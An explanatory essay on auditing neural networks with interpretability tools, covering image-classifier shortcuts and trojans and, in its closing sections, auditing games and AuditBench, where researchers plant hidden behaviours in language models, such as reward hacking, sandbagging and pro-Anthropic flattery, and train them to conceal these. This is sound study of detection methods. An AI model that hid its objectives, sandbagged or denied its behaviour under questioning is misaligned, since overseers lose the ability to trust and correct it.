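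loss recovered = (loss with the layer at zero − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the layer at zero − original loss)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Suppose it is normally 2, rises to 12 when the layer's output is set to zero, and is 2.2 when the reconstruction is used instead. The reconstruction avoids 9.8 of the 10-point increase, so it scores 98%. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction can score high.

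A larger dictionary would remove only some of the leftover error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found that a linear function of the original activations could typically predict about half of each SAE's error. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, presumably because it contains features that the smaller ones had not learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of active features per token was held fixed. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

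Training on data from a single domain may help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that, on two Gemma models, SAEs trained this way consistently explained about 15–20% more of the variation than general-purpose ones. For the hospital, this would mean training the dictionary on chest films.

Averages over a whole collection do not tell the reviewer which films to examine. She can find those by running the replacement test on each film separately:

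effect of the leftover = score with the original activations − score with the reconstruction

If a film scores 0.93 normally and 0.55 with the reconstruction, 0.38 of the score depends on something that is not on the list. To find out what it is, she can put the film aside and study it by editing the image or training a probe. A small difference is weaker evidence, because two missing features with opposite effects could cancel out. Retraining with a larger dictionary may not fix the worst cases, because Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

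### Prototypes and unusual predictions

A network can also go wrong on a film by using familiar features in an odd mixture. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, developed prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) to pick out such predictions. The method has five steps:

1. For each training image of a class, compute how relevant every feature was to the prediction, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Scale the relevances so that their absolute values add up to 1. Each prediction is now a row of numbers, ν.
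2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the rows. This describes them as a few overlapping clouds, each with a centre μ, a shape Σ and a weight λ: p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …
3. Treat the centre of each cloud as a prototype, and show the reviewer the training image nearest to it together with its most relevant features.
4. For a new prediction, compute log p(ν). A low value means that the prediction is far from all the prototypes of its class.
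5. Subtract the nearest prototype from the new prediction. The difference, ν − μ, shows which features the network used more or less than usual.

In the experiments, each neuron counted as one feature. The method uses relevance instead of activation so that features that are present but unused do not affect the result.

Suppose the prototype for "collapsed lung" has relevances of 0.6 for the lung edge, 0.3 for the drain and 0.1 for the "R" marker. A new film has relevances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the same features. The differences are −0.5, 0 and +0.5, so the network relied on the marker far more than usual, and a person should look at the film. A film that matches the prototype exactly would pass, although 30% of its relevance comes from the drain.

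For this reason, the reviewer has to judge the prototypes themselves before letting software clear anything that resembles them. ImageNet's "carton" class shows why. The most relevant feature of its prototype was a grey watermark in Chinese that covers the whole picture, so a carton recognised by its watermark counted as an ordinary prediction. The class also had a cluster of predictions far from the prototype, made on pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where the network was using the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers allowed more prototypes, one of them represented these cat pictures. A reviewer who looks at both the prototypes and the outliers would find the cat pictures whether or not they had their own prototype.

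The prototypes also exposed labelling mistakes, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses among the railway carriages in "passenger car". Reviewing the prototypes is practical for ImageNet, where eight per class would make 8,000 and take one person 100 hours at 45 seconds each. The user has to choose how many prototypes each class gets. More prototypes fit the data better, but they vary more when fitted to different parts of the training set, and with few images the estimated shapes of the clouds become unstable.

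Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes) and CUB-200 (11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird). In the hardest test, they fitted prototypes to eight ImageNet classes from one family of animals, such as terriers or snakes, and checked whether predictions on five other classes from that family stood out. The AUC was 0.709 for VGG-16, 0.788 for ResNet-18 and 0.828 for EfficientNet-B0. When they used activations instead of relevances, it was between 0.543 and 0.608.

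Detection at this level misses many outliers. If the scores of ordinary and outlying predictions followed bell curves of equal width, a reviewer willing to look at one in ten ordinary predictions would catch about 31% of the outliers with VGG-16 and 52% with EfficientNet-B0. A well-chosen layer might do better, since these results are averages over many layers and later layers generally scored higher.

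PCX did much better at spotting pictures from unrelated collections, such as textures or street scenes. These are the average AUCs over the three networks, with the best of three established detection methods for comparison:

| Network trained on | PCX | Best established method |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.980 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.872 | 0.895 |
| ImageNet (50 classes tested) | 0.991 | 0.996 |

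PCX flags unfamiliar inputs about as well as methods that do only that, and it also shows which features led to the flag. For a hospital, though, the lower figures are the better guide, because a film with an unfamiliar kind of drain is more like a terrier of another breed than a picture of a texture.

In one of the misses, the ImageNet network classified a blurry picture from an unrelated collection as a Windsor tie, and PCX counted the prediction as ordinary. Many training pictures of ties are blurry, and blur was also the most relevant feature of the prototype. An outlier detector that measures departures from the network's normal behavior cannot flag a shortcut that is part of that behavior.

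*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX to networks that outline floods and find cars in drone images. One network had marked a roof window as a white car. PCX flagged the prediction because it relied unusually heavily on a feature for the side windows of white vehicles. The training pictures of cars formed four groups, one of which contained various blurry cars and made up 11% of the examples. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning the user whenever a new prediction falls in that group. A reviewer can set the same warning for any group she distrusts. This was a pilot study and the roof window is a single example, so the study doesn't show how often PCX catches such errors.

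### How many items to check

The plan clears features with expected, high-scoring names after checking only a random sample of them. Suppose the reviewer draws 300 names, compares each with its examples and finds none wrong. If a share p of all the names were wrong, she would draw 300 correct ones with probability:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.0099. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the names are wrong. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.) At 45 seconds a name, the check takes less than four hours. If one of the 300 is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

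In a dictionary of 73,728 entries, 1% still allows for about 730 wrong names. The calculation also assumes that she drew the names at random from the whole group she wants to clear, and that she recognises a wrong name when she sees one. If she looks only at the strongest examples, she will pass names that are too broad, and the 1% does not cover those. The calculation also does not account for how much each feature matters. One drain feature misnamed "lung edge" could do more harm than hundreds of bad names on features with tiny effects, so she should check all the features with large effects and sample from the rest.

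Sampling names cannot reveal how many shortcuts the tool missed, because those are not on the list. For that, researchers plant shortcuts in networks and count how many the tool finds. Suppose it finds 17 out of 20, or 85%. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for such cases, gives a 95% range for an observed share q in n trials, with z = 1.96:

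(q + z²/2n ± z √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 17 out of 20, the range is about 64% to 95%. For 85 out of 100, it would be 77% to 91%.

The difference matters when a network has several shortcuts. If it has three, and the tool's chances of finding each are independent, a detection rate of 85% means the tool finds all three 61% of the time, compared with 26% of the time at a rate of 64%. The range also applies only to shortcuts like those planted. Success with 20 printed tags is weak evidence that the tool would find blurred backgrounds, which heat maps failed to reveal even to researchers who knew about them, or a shortcut that appears in one film in a thousand.

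### Over-reliance

All of this assumes that the reviewer properly examines what the tool sends her. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. It also reports evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, though the strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

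Researchers call acting on wrong advice an error of commission and missing an unflagged problem an error of omission. A reviewer who accepts the name "lung edge" for a feature that responds to drains makes an error of commission, which she could have caught by looking at the patches. If she never thinks of drains because the list has no drain feature, she makes an error of omission, which checking the entries more carefully would not prevent.

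Explanations do not reliably protect people from over-reliance. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper critical of the field, people tend to take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that users tend to believe plausible-sounding text without examining it closely, which is a reason to be wary of fluent feature names written by a language model. In an experiment on parole decisions reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so the figures do not show how much of that agreement was misplaced.

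Experts may be less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had experts doing tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. A radiologist who has to answer for the network may therefore be more careful than the paid workers who judged ImageNet's features. But these studies concern advice on single cases, and people might behave differently when examining hundreds of features in a day.

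Two findings suggest how to organise the review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies this research to language models that use software tools, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Comparing a name with twelve patches is easy, so feature lists have an advantage over long written justifications. People also rely less on an AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The reviewer could write down the shortcuts she expects before opening the list, and name the patches herself before seeing the name the tool gives them. A colleague could slip some deliberately wrong names into the list and count how many she accepts.

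Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, addresses over-reliance as part of human oversight. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, and override or stop the system. This protects people such as the radiologist who uses the classifier on patients. It does not directly cover a reviewer who works through a feature list before release, and it sets no number of features or films that someone must check. Requiring awareness of over-reliance is also modest, because the better-supported remedies change the order in which people see things.

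These duties do not apply yet. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to a Commission proposal on the website of the Council of the EU. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal for this law changed the timing of Articles 9 to 15 but not their content.

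AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include assessing people's creditworthiness. Under the proposal reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the later date applies to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law. A chest X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall into this group, so its provider would have until August 2028.

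## Whether reviewers find more flaws with these tools

Working through a feature list takes hours that the reviewer could spend looking at errors or sampling films. The list is worth that time only if she finds more flaws per hour with it than without it.

In a fair test, two groups of reviewers would examine the same network for the same number of hours, and only one group would have the tool. The researchers would know which flaws the network has, usually because they planted some. They would then count the real flaws and false alarms each group reported per hour of reviewer time.

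False alarms matter because someone has to check them. Suppose each suspected flaw takes half an hour to check. A reviewer with the tool lists ten in two hours, and four are real, so she finds four flaws in seven hours, or 0.57 an hour. A reviewer without the tool lists four in two hours, and three are real, so she finds three flaws in four hours, or 0.75 an hour. The reviewer with the tool finds more flaws in total but fewer per hour.

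None of the main studies measured how many flaws people found per hour with and without a tool. Most measured how often people got an answer right, and some recorded how long their sessions lasted.

### Twelve flaws planted in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each flaw was a trojan, a hidden rule that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a certain trigger. The researchers planted the trojans by adding triggers to a small share of the ImageNet images, changing those images' labels, and training the network for two more passes over the dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points.

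| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles were meant to work on any image, and half only on images of one class. The green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The objects are most like ordinary shortcuts, because the researchers only relabelled photographs that already contained them. The network learned to label pictures with a fork as "cicada", much as it might learn from ordinary data to associate forks with food.

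Casper and colleagues first tried 16 heat-map methods on images that contained a patch, such as a picture of a clownfish. They measured how closely each map matched the patch's outline and compared the methods with a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The measure is strict, since a map that marked only the clownfish's stripes would score badly but could still alert a reviewer. But the methods also had a large advantage because they were given images that contained the patch, and a reviewer who has no such image cannot make a heat map of it.

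Feature-synthesis tools do not need such a picture, because they generate images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own, each with a separate group of 100 people. For each flaw, participants saw ten pictures from their group's tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools, for a total of 1,000 participants.

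| What the tool produces | How well people did |
|---|---|
| Patches from an image generator that fool the network (two tools) | Among the best |
| Real photographs that resemble such patches (SNAFUE) | Among the best |
| Pictures that maximise the score of the wrong answer (two versions) | One among the best, one without clear success |
| Patches optimised directly, without an image generator | In between |
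| Pictures of ten inner neurons linked to the wrong answer (two versions) | Worse than pictures of the answer itself |
| Reconstructed triggers from a security tool (TABOR) | No clear success |

With the best single tool, people picked the correct trigger from eight options 49% of the time. If those who did not recognise the trigger guessed evenly among the options, only about 42% recognised it. People did slightly better with all nine tools together than with any one alone, but the difference could be due to chance. No tool reliably revealed the styles.

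The pictures of inner neurons come closest to a feature list, and their poor results are a reason for caution about using single neurons as units. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together recognise a trigger, and that many of the pictured neurons had little to do with it. Their method of choosing neurons may also have contributed to the poor results. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary test images and kept the ten neurons for which this raised the wrong answer's score most. A neuron that responds only to clownfish stickers would have an activation near zero on those images, so doubling it would barely change the score. A ranking by mean contribution misses rare watermarks for much the same reason.

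Real reviews are harder than this test. The researchers told each tool which wrong answer to investigate and, where a trigger worked on only one class, which class that was. A reviewer without this information would need 10,000 pictures, ten for each of 1,000 possible answers, and there are 999,000 pairs of a true class and a wrong answer. Planted triggers also tend to have an unusually strong effect on the output, so they may be easier to find than natural flaws. Nobody could raise a false alarm about a sound network, because every question had a trigger and the right answer was always among the options. Casper and colleagues suspect that some people chose correctly from useless pictures because random noise happened to look most like the right option. They do not report how long people took.

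SNAFUE also found flaws that nobody had planted. In a smaller ImageNet network, it found that pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope could change the network's answer to "carton". The prototypes that Dreyer and colleagues examined had also shown cats serving as evidence for "carton", so two unrelated tools point to the same shortcut. But SNAFUE can also miss triggers. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to its pool of photographs, only two of them appeared among its ten best matches.

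### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four triggers that the researchers kept secret for a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One challenge was to beat the 49%, which a team led by Yun did with an improved version of one of the patch generators. Another was to identify the secret triggers by any means. These were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

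| Entry | Secret triggers found | Compared the network with a clean one |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 | no |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 | no |
| FEUD | 3 of 4 | no |
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 | yes |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | 4 of 4 | yes |

TextCAVs, by Nicolson, is the entry most like a feature-level highlighting tool, because it returns a list of named features. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists words related to each ImageNet class.
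2. CLIP turns each word into a vector, and a small trained layer converts this into a direction in the network's activations. Unlike TCAV, the method needs no example images of the feature.
3. As in TCAV, the gradient along that direction gives the network's sensitivity to the feature.
4. The tool lists the five features for which this sensitivity exceeds that of a clean ImageNet network by the most.

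The last step removes everything that both networks legitimately use, so what remains is likely to be the planted flaw. Both entries that found all four triggers relied on such a comparison. A hospital that buys a pneumothorax classifier has no clean copy of it, and a classifier from another company may depend on drains too. Without a clean network, an expert can still test individual words, but has to think of trying "drain" to find this flaw.

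Four triggers are also a very small sample, and detecting all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 51% by the Wilson formula. The styles remained unsolved in the multiple-choice test. Changes that affect the whole image, like these styles and the blurred backgrounds that heat maps failed to reveal, seem much harder to recognise than objects.

### Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

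*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge individual predictions, in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. It covered four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photographs. These patches resemble the example patches on a feature list.

In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the network's answer, but not the name of the species. They judged whether the answer was right.

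| Method | Right answers people believed | Wrong answers people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed most of the wrong answers with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but they had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge the answers by, because the species names were hidden. The figures therefore don't show that people would have believed fewer wrong answers without explanations.

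The gap between the two columns, which shows how well people told correct predictions from incorrect ones, was about 20 points for ProtoPNet and 5 for Grad-CAM. However, ProtoPNet sessions averaged 13.6 minutes and Grad-CAM sessions 6.9, so ProtoPNet's advantage is smaller after accounting for time.

In another task, people had to choose the right answer from four candidates, each with its own explanation. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right. When it was wrong, which is when a reviewer looking for errors needs help, they succeeded only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. People's ratings of how alike patches look also had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. A reviewer may therefore see no resemblance between patches that a network treats as the same thing.

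*HIVE* may underrate the patch methods. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* sorts the patches by class and hides their activation values, so people do not see how the network reaches its answer.

### Whether people can predict the network

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations teach people a rule they can apply to new images. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers to seven new images without maps. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 720 who passed their checks.

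One network distinguished huskies from wolves mostly by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its answers 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. Three of the six heat-map methods helped significantly with this network. Three also helped with a network that sorted leaves into two plant families, but none helped with a network that confused kit foxes and red foxes.

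Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for the foxes because they mark much the same parts of both animals. Knowing that the network uses the ears does not show which ear shape it associates with a kit fox. Reliance on snow is easier to recognize from a map because snow lies outside the animal and needs no further description.

Feature lists are supposed to supply what is missing. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested their factorised features in the same way and report a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios. This is some of the better evidence that features help people understand a network. But a person can learn that snow leads to "wolf" and predict the network's answers well without considering whether this is a flaw.

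### Feature lists against a plain grid of images

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, came closer to a fair test, because they compared explanations with simple inspection of the network's answers. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks. "Peeky" has its legs turned inwards and "Stretchy" outwards, but colour and block shape also went with the class in the training data. The researchers then changed one property at a time to see how often the network's answer changed:

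| Property changed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% |
| Block shape | 3.9% |
| Background | 2.6% |

The changes for the background went in no consistent direction, so the background counted as irrelevant. The 240 participants rated each property as relevant or irrelevant to the network, so both missed biases and false alarms can be counted. One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. Another saw features that an algorithm had extracted, with example pictures and highlighted regions. A third saw counterfactual images. Every group saw the same number of pictures.

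People did better with the plain grid than with the feature list. The counterfactual images worked about as well as the grid overall, though they helped people judge some properties more accurately.

This is a serious result for feature-level tools, but the list was weak. Its five features correlated only modestly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), and it neither named the features nor showed the effect of removing one. Highlighting a region also cannot separate an animal's colour from the shape of its blocks, because both are in the same place. A list that included "red animal" and its measured effect might have done much better. Even so, a tool that takes more resources than a sorted grid of pictures should have to perform better than the grid.

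People may also see a shortcut and not object to it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each was in danger. Five further images showed what the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the photograph, this suggested that the AI depended on the background. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

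| Property | Rating when all five images matched | Rating when they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Someone alert to shortcuts should give a lower rating when the background always matches. Only five of the 59 people clearly did, even though an instruction video had warned them that too much similarity casts doubt on whether the AI will work on new images. Fourteen gave a higher rating, and for the other 40 it made little difference.

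But nobody had asked the participants to look for shortcuts. The ImageNet workers had the easier task of saying whether a highlighted area was part of the object. A tool should therefore ask the reviewer directly whether each feature is legitimate evidence. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a user study that does this by asking people to mark spurious features for removal. The study also explains shortcuts to them beforehand and adds possible shortcuts to one of the lists, so it tests whether people can sort a list when they know what to look for.

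Reviewers who judge a feature to be flawed may still approve the network. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a network fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

### Example photographs and synthetic pictures

The examples on a feature list can be real images or synthetic pictures generated to activate the feature strongly. Borowski (2020) compared the two in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by having people predict which images would activate a feature. With synthetic pictures, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real images, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. This held for both experts and lay people.

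Zimmermann and colleagues later asked people to predict how covering part of an image would change a neuron's activation, and synthetic pictures again helped no more than real ones. Synthetic pictures can also be misleading. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the pictures showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary images. They also found that unaltered networks process synthetic pictures quite differently from photographs. A reviewer approving another company's network should therefore not rely on synthetic pictures alone.

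Real examples are the better default for a feature list, but they can only show what is in the collection. If the trigger is a clownfish sticker and no photograph in the collection contains one, a synthetic picture may be the only way to see it.

### Tools that find groups of failures

Rival tools such as SAFE group a network's failures without having to look inside the network. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) tested two such tools, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, against a random selection of the network's errors, which is roughly what a reviewer examines by hand.

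The network was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs, and its flaws had arisen naturally. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, wrote a guess about where the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then searched for images that fitted each guess and measured the network's accuracy on them. A guess counted as correct if that accuracy was at least 20 points below the network's accuracy for the object in general. The researchers found enough images to test 136 of the 180 guesses.

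The students took 30 to 55 minutes, which is about 13 to 24 groups an hour. Johnson and colleagues did not time the tools separately, but at an assumed 15 groups an hour for each, the results would be:

| Source of the images | Correct guesses | Right per hour | Wrong per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 5 | 10 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7 | 8 |
| DOMINO | 73% | 11 | 4 |

Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The hourly figures may include the same flaw more than once, since several groups can lead to the same guess. They may also understate the benefit, because the students found the tools' groups easier to describe and may have worked through them faster. Still, this comparison comes closest to the fair test, and DOMINO, which did best, doesn't list internal features.

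Guesses that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all guesses made with the two tools. This is probably because the tools select for errors. Suppose the network detects most giraffes behind fences but misses 20 of them. A tool may put those 20 in one group, and a student who sees only that group would conclude that fences are the problem. Students also disagreed about what the images had in common. Three students looked at each group, and all three wrote equivalent guesses for only a quarter of the groups. For 30% of the groups, all three disagreed.

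Failure groups and feature lists suit different flaws. DOMINO, like HUDD and SAFE, starts from errors, so it would miss a network's reliance on a drain when the network's answer is correct. It also cannot reveal a planted trigger that never appears in the test images. A feature list could reveal the reliance on the drain, but none of these studies gave both kinds of tool to reviewers of the same network.

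In newer systems, a language model, rather than a person, describes the groups. Johnson and colleagues note that earlier attempts at automatic description often produced nonsense. Current language models should write much better descriptions, but a fluent description of 20 selected errors can be as wrong as a student's guess. Either can be checked by finding more images that fit the description, including ones the network got right, and measuring the network's accuracy on them.

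## Auditing language models with feature readouts

An image classifier gives each input a score for every class in a fixed list, so a tool can measure how much each feature adds to a score. A chatbot writes text, so there is usually no single number to trace back to features. Its flaws are also harder to identify because they are tendencies, such as flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes, that may appear in only some conversations and look harmless in any one of them.

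Finding such tendencies by hand means reading transcripts. Petri, an open-source tool that runs test conversations automatically, can easily produce about 300 transcripts for one model. At five minutes each, reading them would take a person 25 hours. A feature readout lists the features that are active while the model processes a text. It would save time if it helped an auditor decide what to look for.

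Some language models have a simple output, which makes them more like image classifiers. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* describes a model that only classifies whether an AI wrote a text. The researchers rebuilt it as a weighted sum of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), keeping only features whose automatically generated names predicted their activity well. On texts like those in training, the rebuilt detector had an F1 score of 96.8, compared with 98.0 for the original. Both scored about 75 on one set of unfamiliar texts, so the rebuilt version shared the original's weakness. A chatbot doesn't produce a yes-or-no output that could be rebuilt this way.

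### From a prompt to a hypothesis

An auditor who uses an SAE on a chatbot works roughly as follows:

1. Run a set of prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Pass these through the SAE and list the strongest features at each token, with their names.
3. Filter out the noise.
4. Look for a theme in what remains and guess which tendency might explain it.
5. Test the guess by prompting the model in situations where the tendency should appear, and in others where it should not.

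*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that automates the first three steps. It runs 50 fixed prompts and takes the 50 strongest features at each token. If each prompt has 20 tokens, the result is 50,000 entries, far too many to read, so Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, discards features that concern only syntax or other low-level properties. It then rates how well the features at each token fit together, and the tool drops every token rated below 0.4. The researchers chose this threshold by trial, finding that lower ones let in too much noise and higher ones removed too much.

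In one test, the model had a hidden tendency to argue against laws on AI. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which showed the topic but not the tendency. An AI agent conducting the audit had to question the model about policy to establish that it was selectively biased against regulating AI.

The last step is essential because the tool ranks features by activation. A feature for regulation may be active simply because the text mentions regulation, just as a chest X-ray network can detect the "R" marker without using it.

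### Games with human teams

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned to exploit errors in the scoring used to train it, and they had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites the study among those in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped reveal unwanted traits. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result concerns a single flaw. The game included no models without a planted flaw, so it could not show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

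People cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent with interpretability tools in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent succeeded 13% of the time, according to an unofficial summary of the paper on learn-anthropic.pages.dev. Another agent from the paper, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models. The two agents had different tasks, so their results do not show that conversation works better than interpretability tools.

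Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which auditors had to identify models that were hiding their abilities. The auditors did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers tried existing SAEs afterwards, when they already knew which models were hiding abilities. Some of the strongest features looked suspicious, including ones for hedging and refusal. But the strongest feature in the unaltered model also concerned refusal, although that model had refused nothing in the tests, and an auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of a flaw. Taylor and colleagues remain "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped.

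### AuditBench

A game with one or two flaws gives little evidence about which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, show in ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular situations. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

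The researchers planted each behaviour by training one version of the model on conversations that demonstrate it and another on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them to conceal it with one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used examples of answers that do not reveal the behaviour, while a method called KTO also penalised admissions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of concealing produced 56 models.

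The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens of its own, it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per audited model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
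|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful configurations, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers to the agent, without using the audited model's internals.

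Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they use the model's activations. One was the SAE tool, and another was the logit lens, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. The other two steer the model by adding to its activations either a direction associated with honesty or one derived from answers that admit to hidden behaviour.

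How much these five tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Concealed with | Average effect of the white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| documents | SFT | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| conversations | SFT | less than 1 point |
| documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The gain in the first row is weak evidence about SAEs. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than plain chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that activation oracles and the second kind of steering gave the best results, and that SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

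The SAE tool had one clear success. On the model trained with documents and SFT, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with one of 16 with plain chat. However, this was one of the 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, and the agent did better on it with other tools. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with batches of raw text, which required no access to the model's activations.

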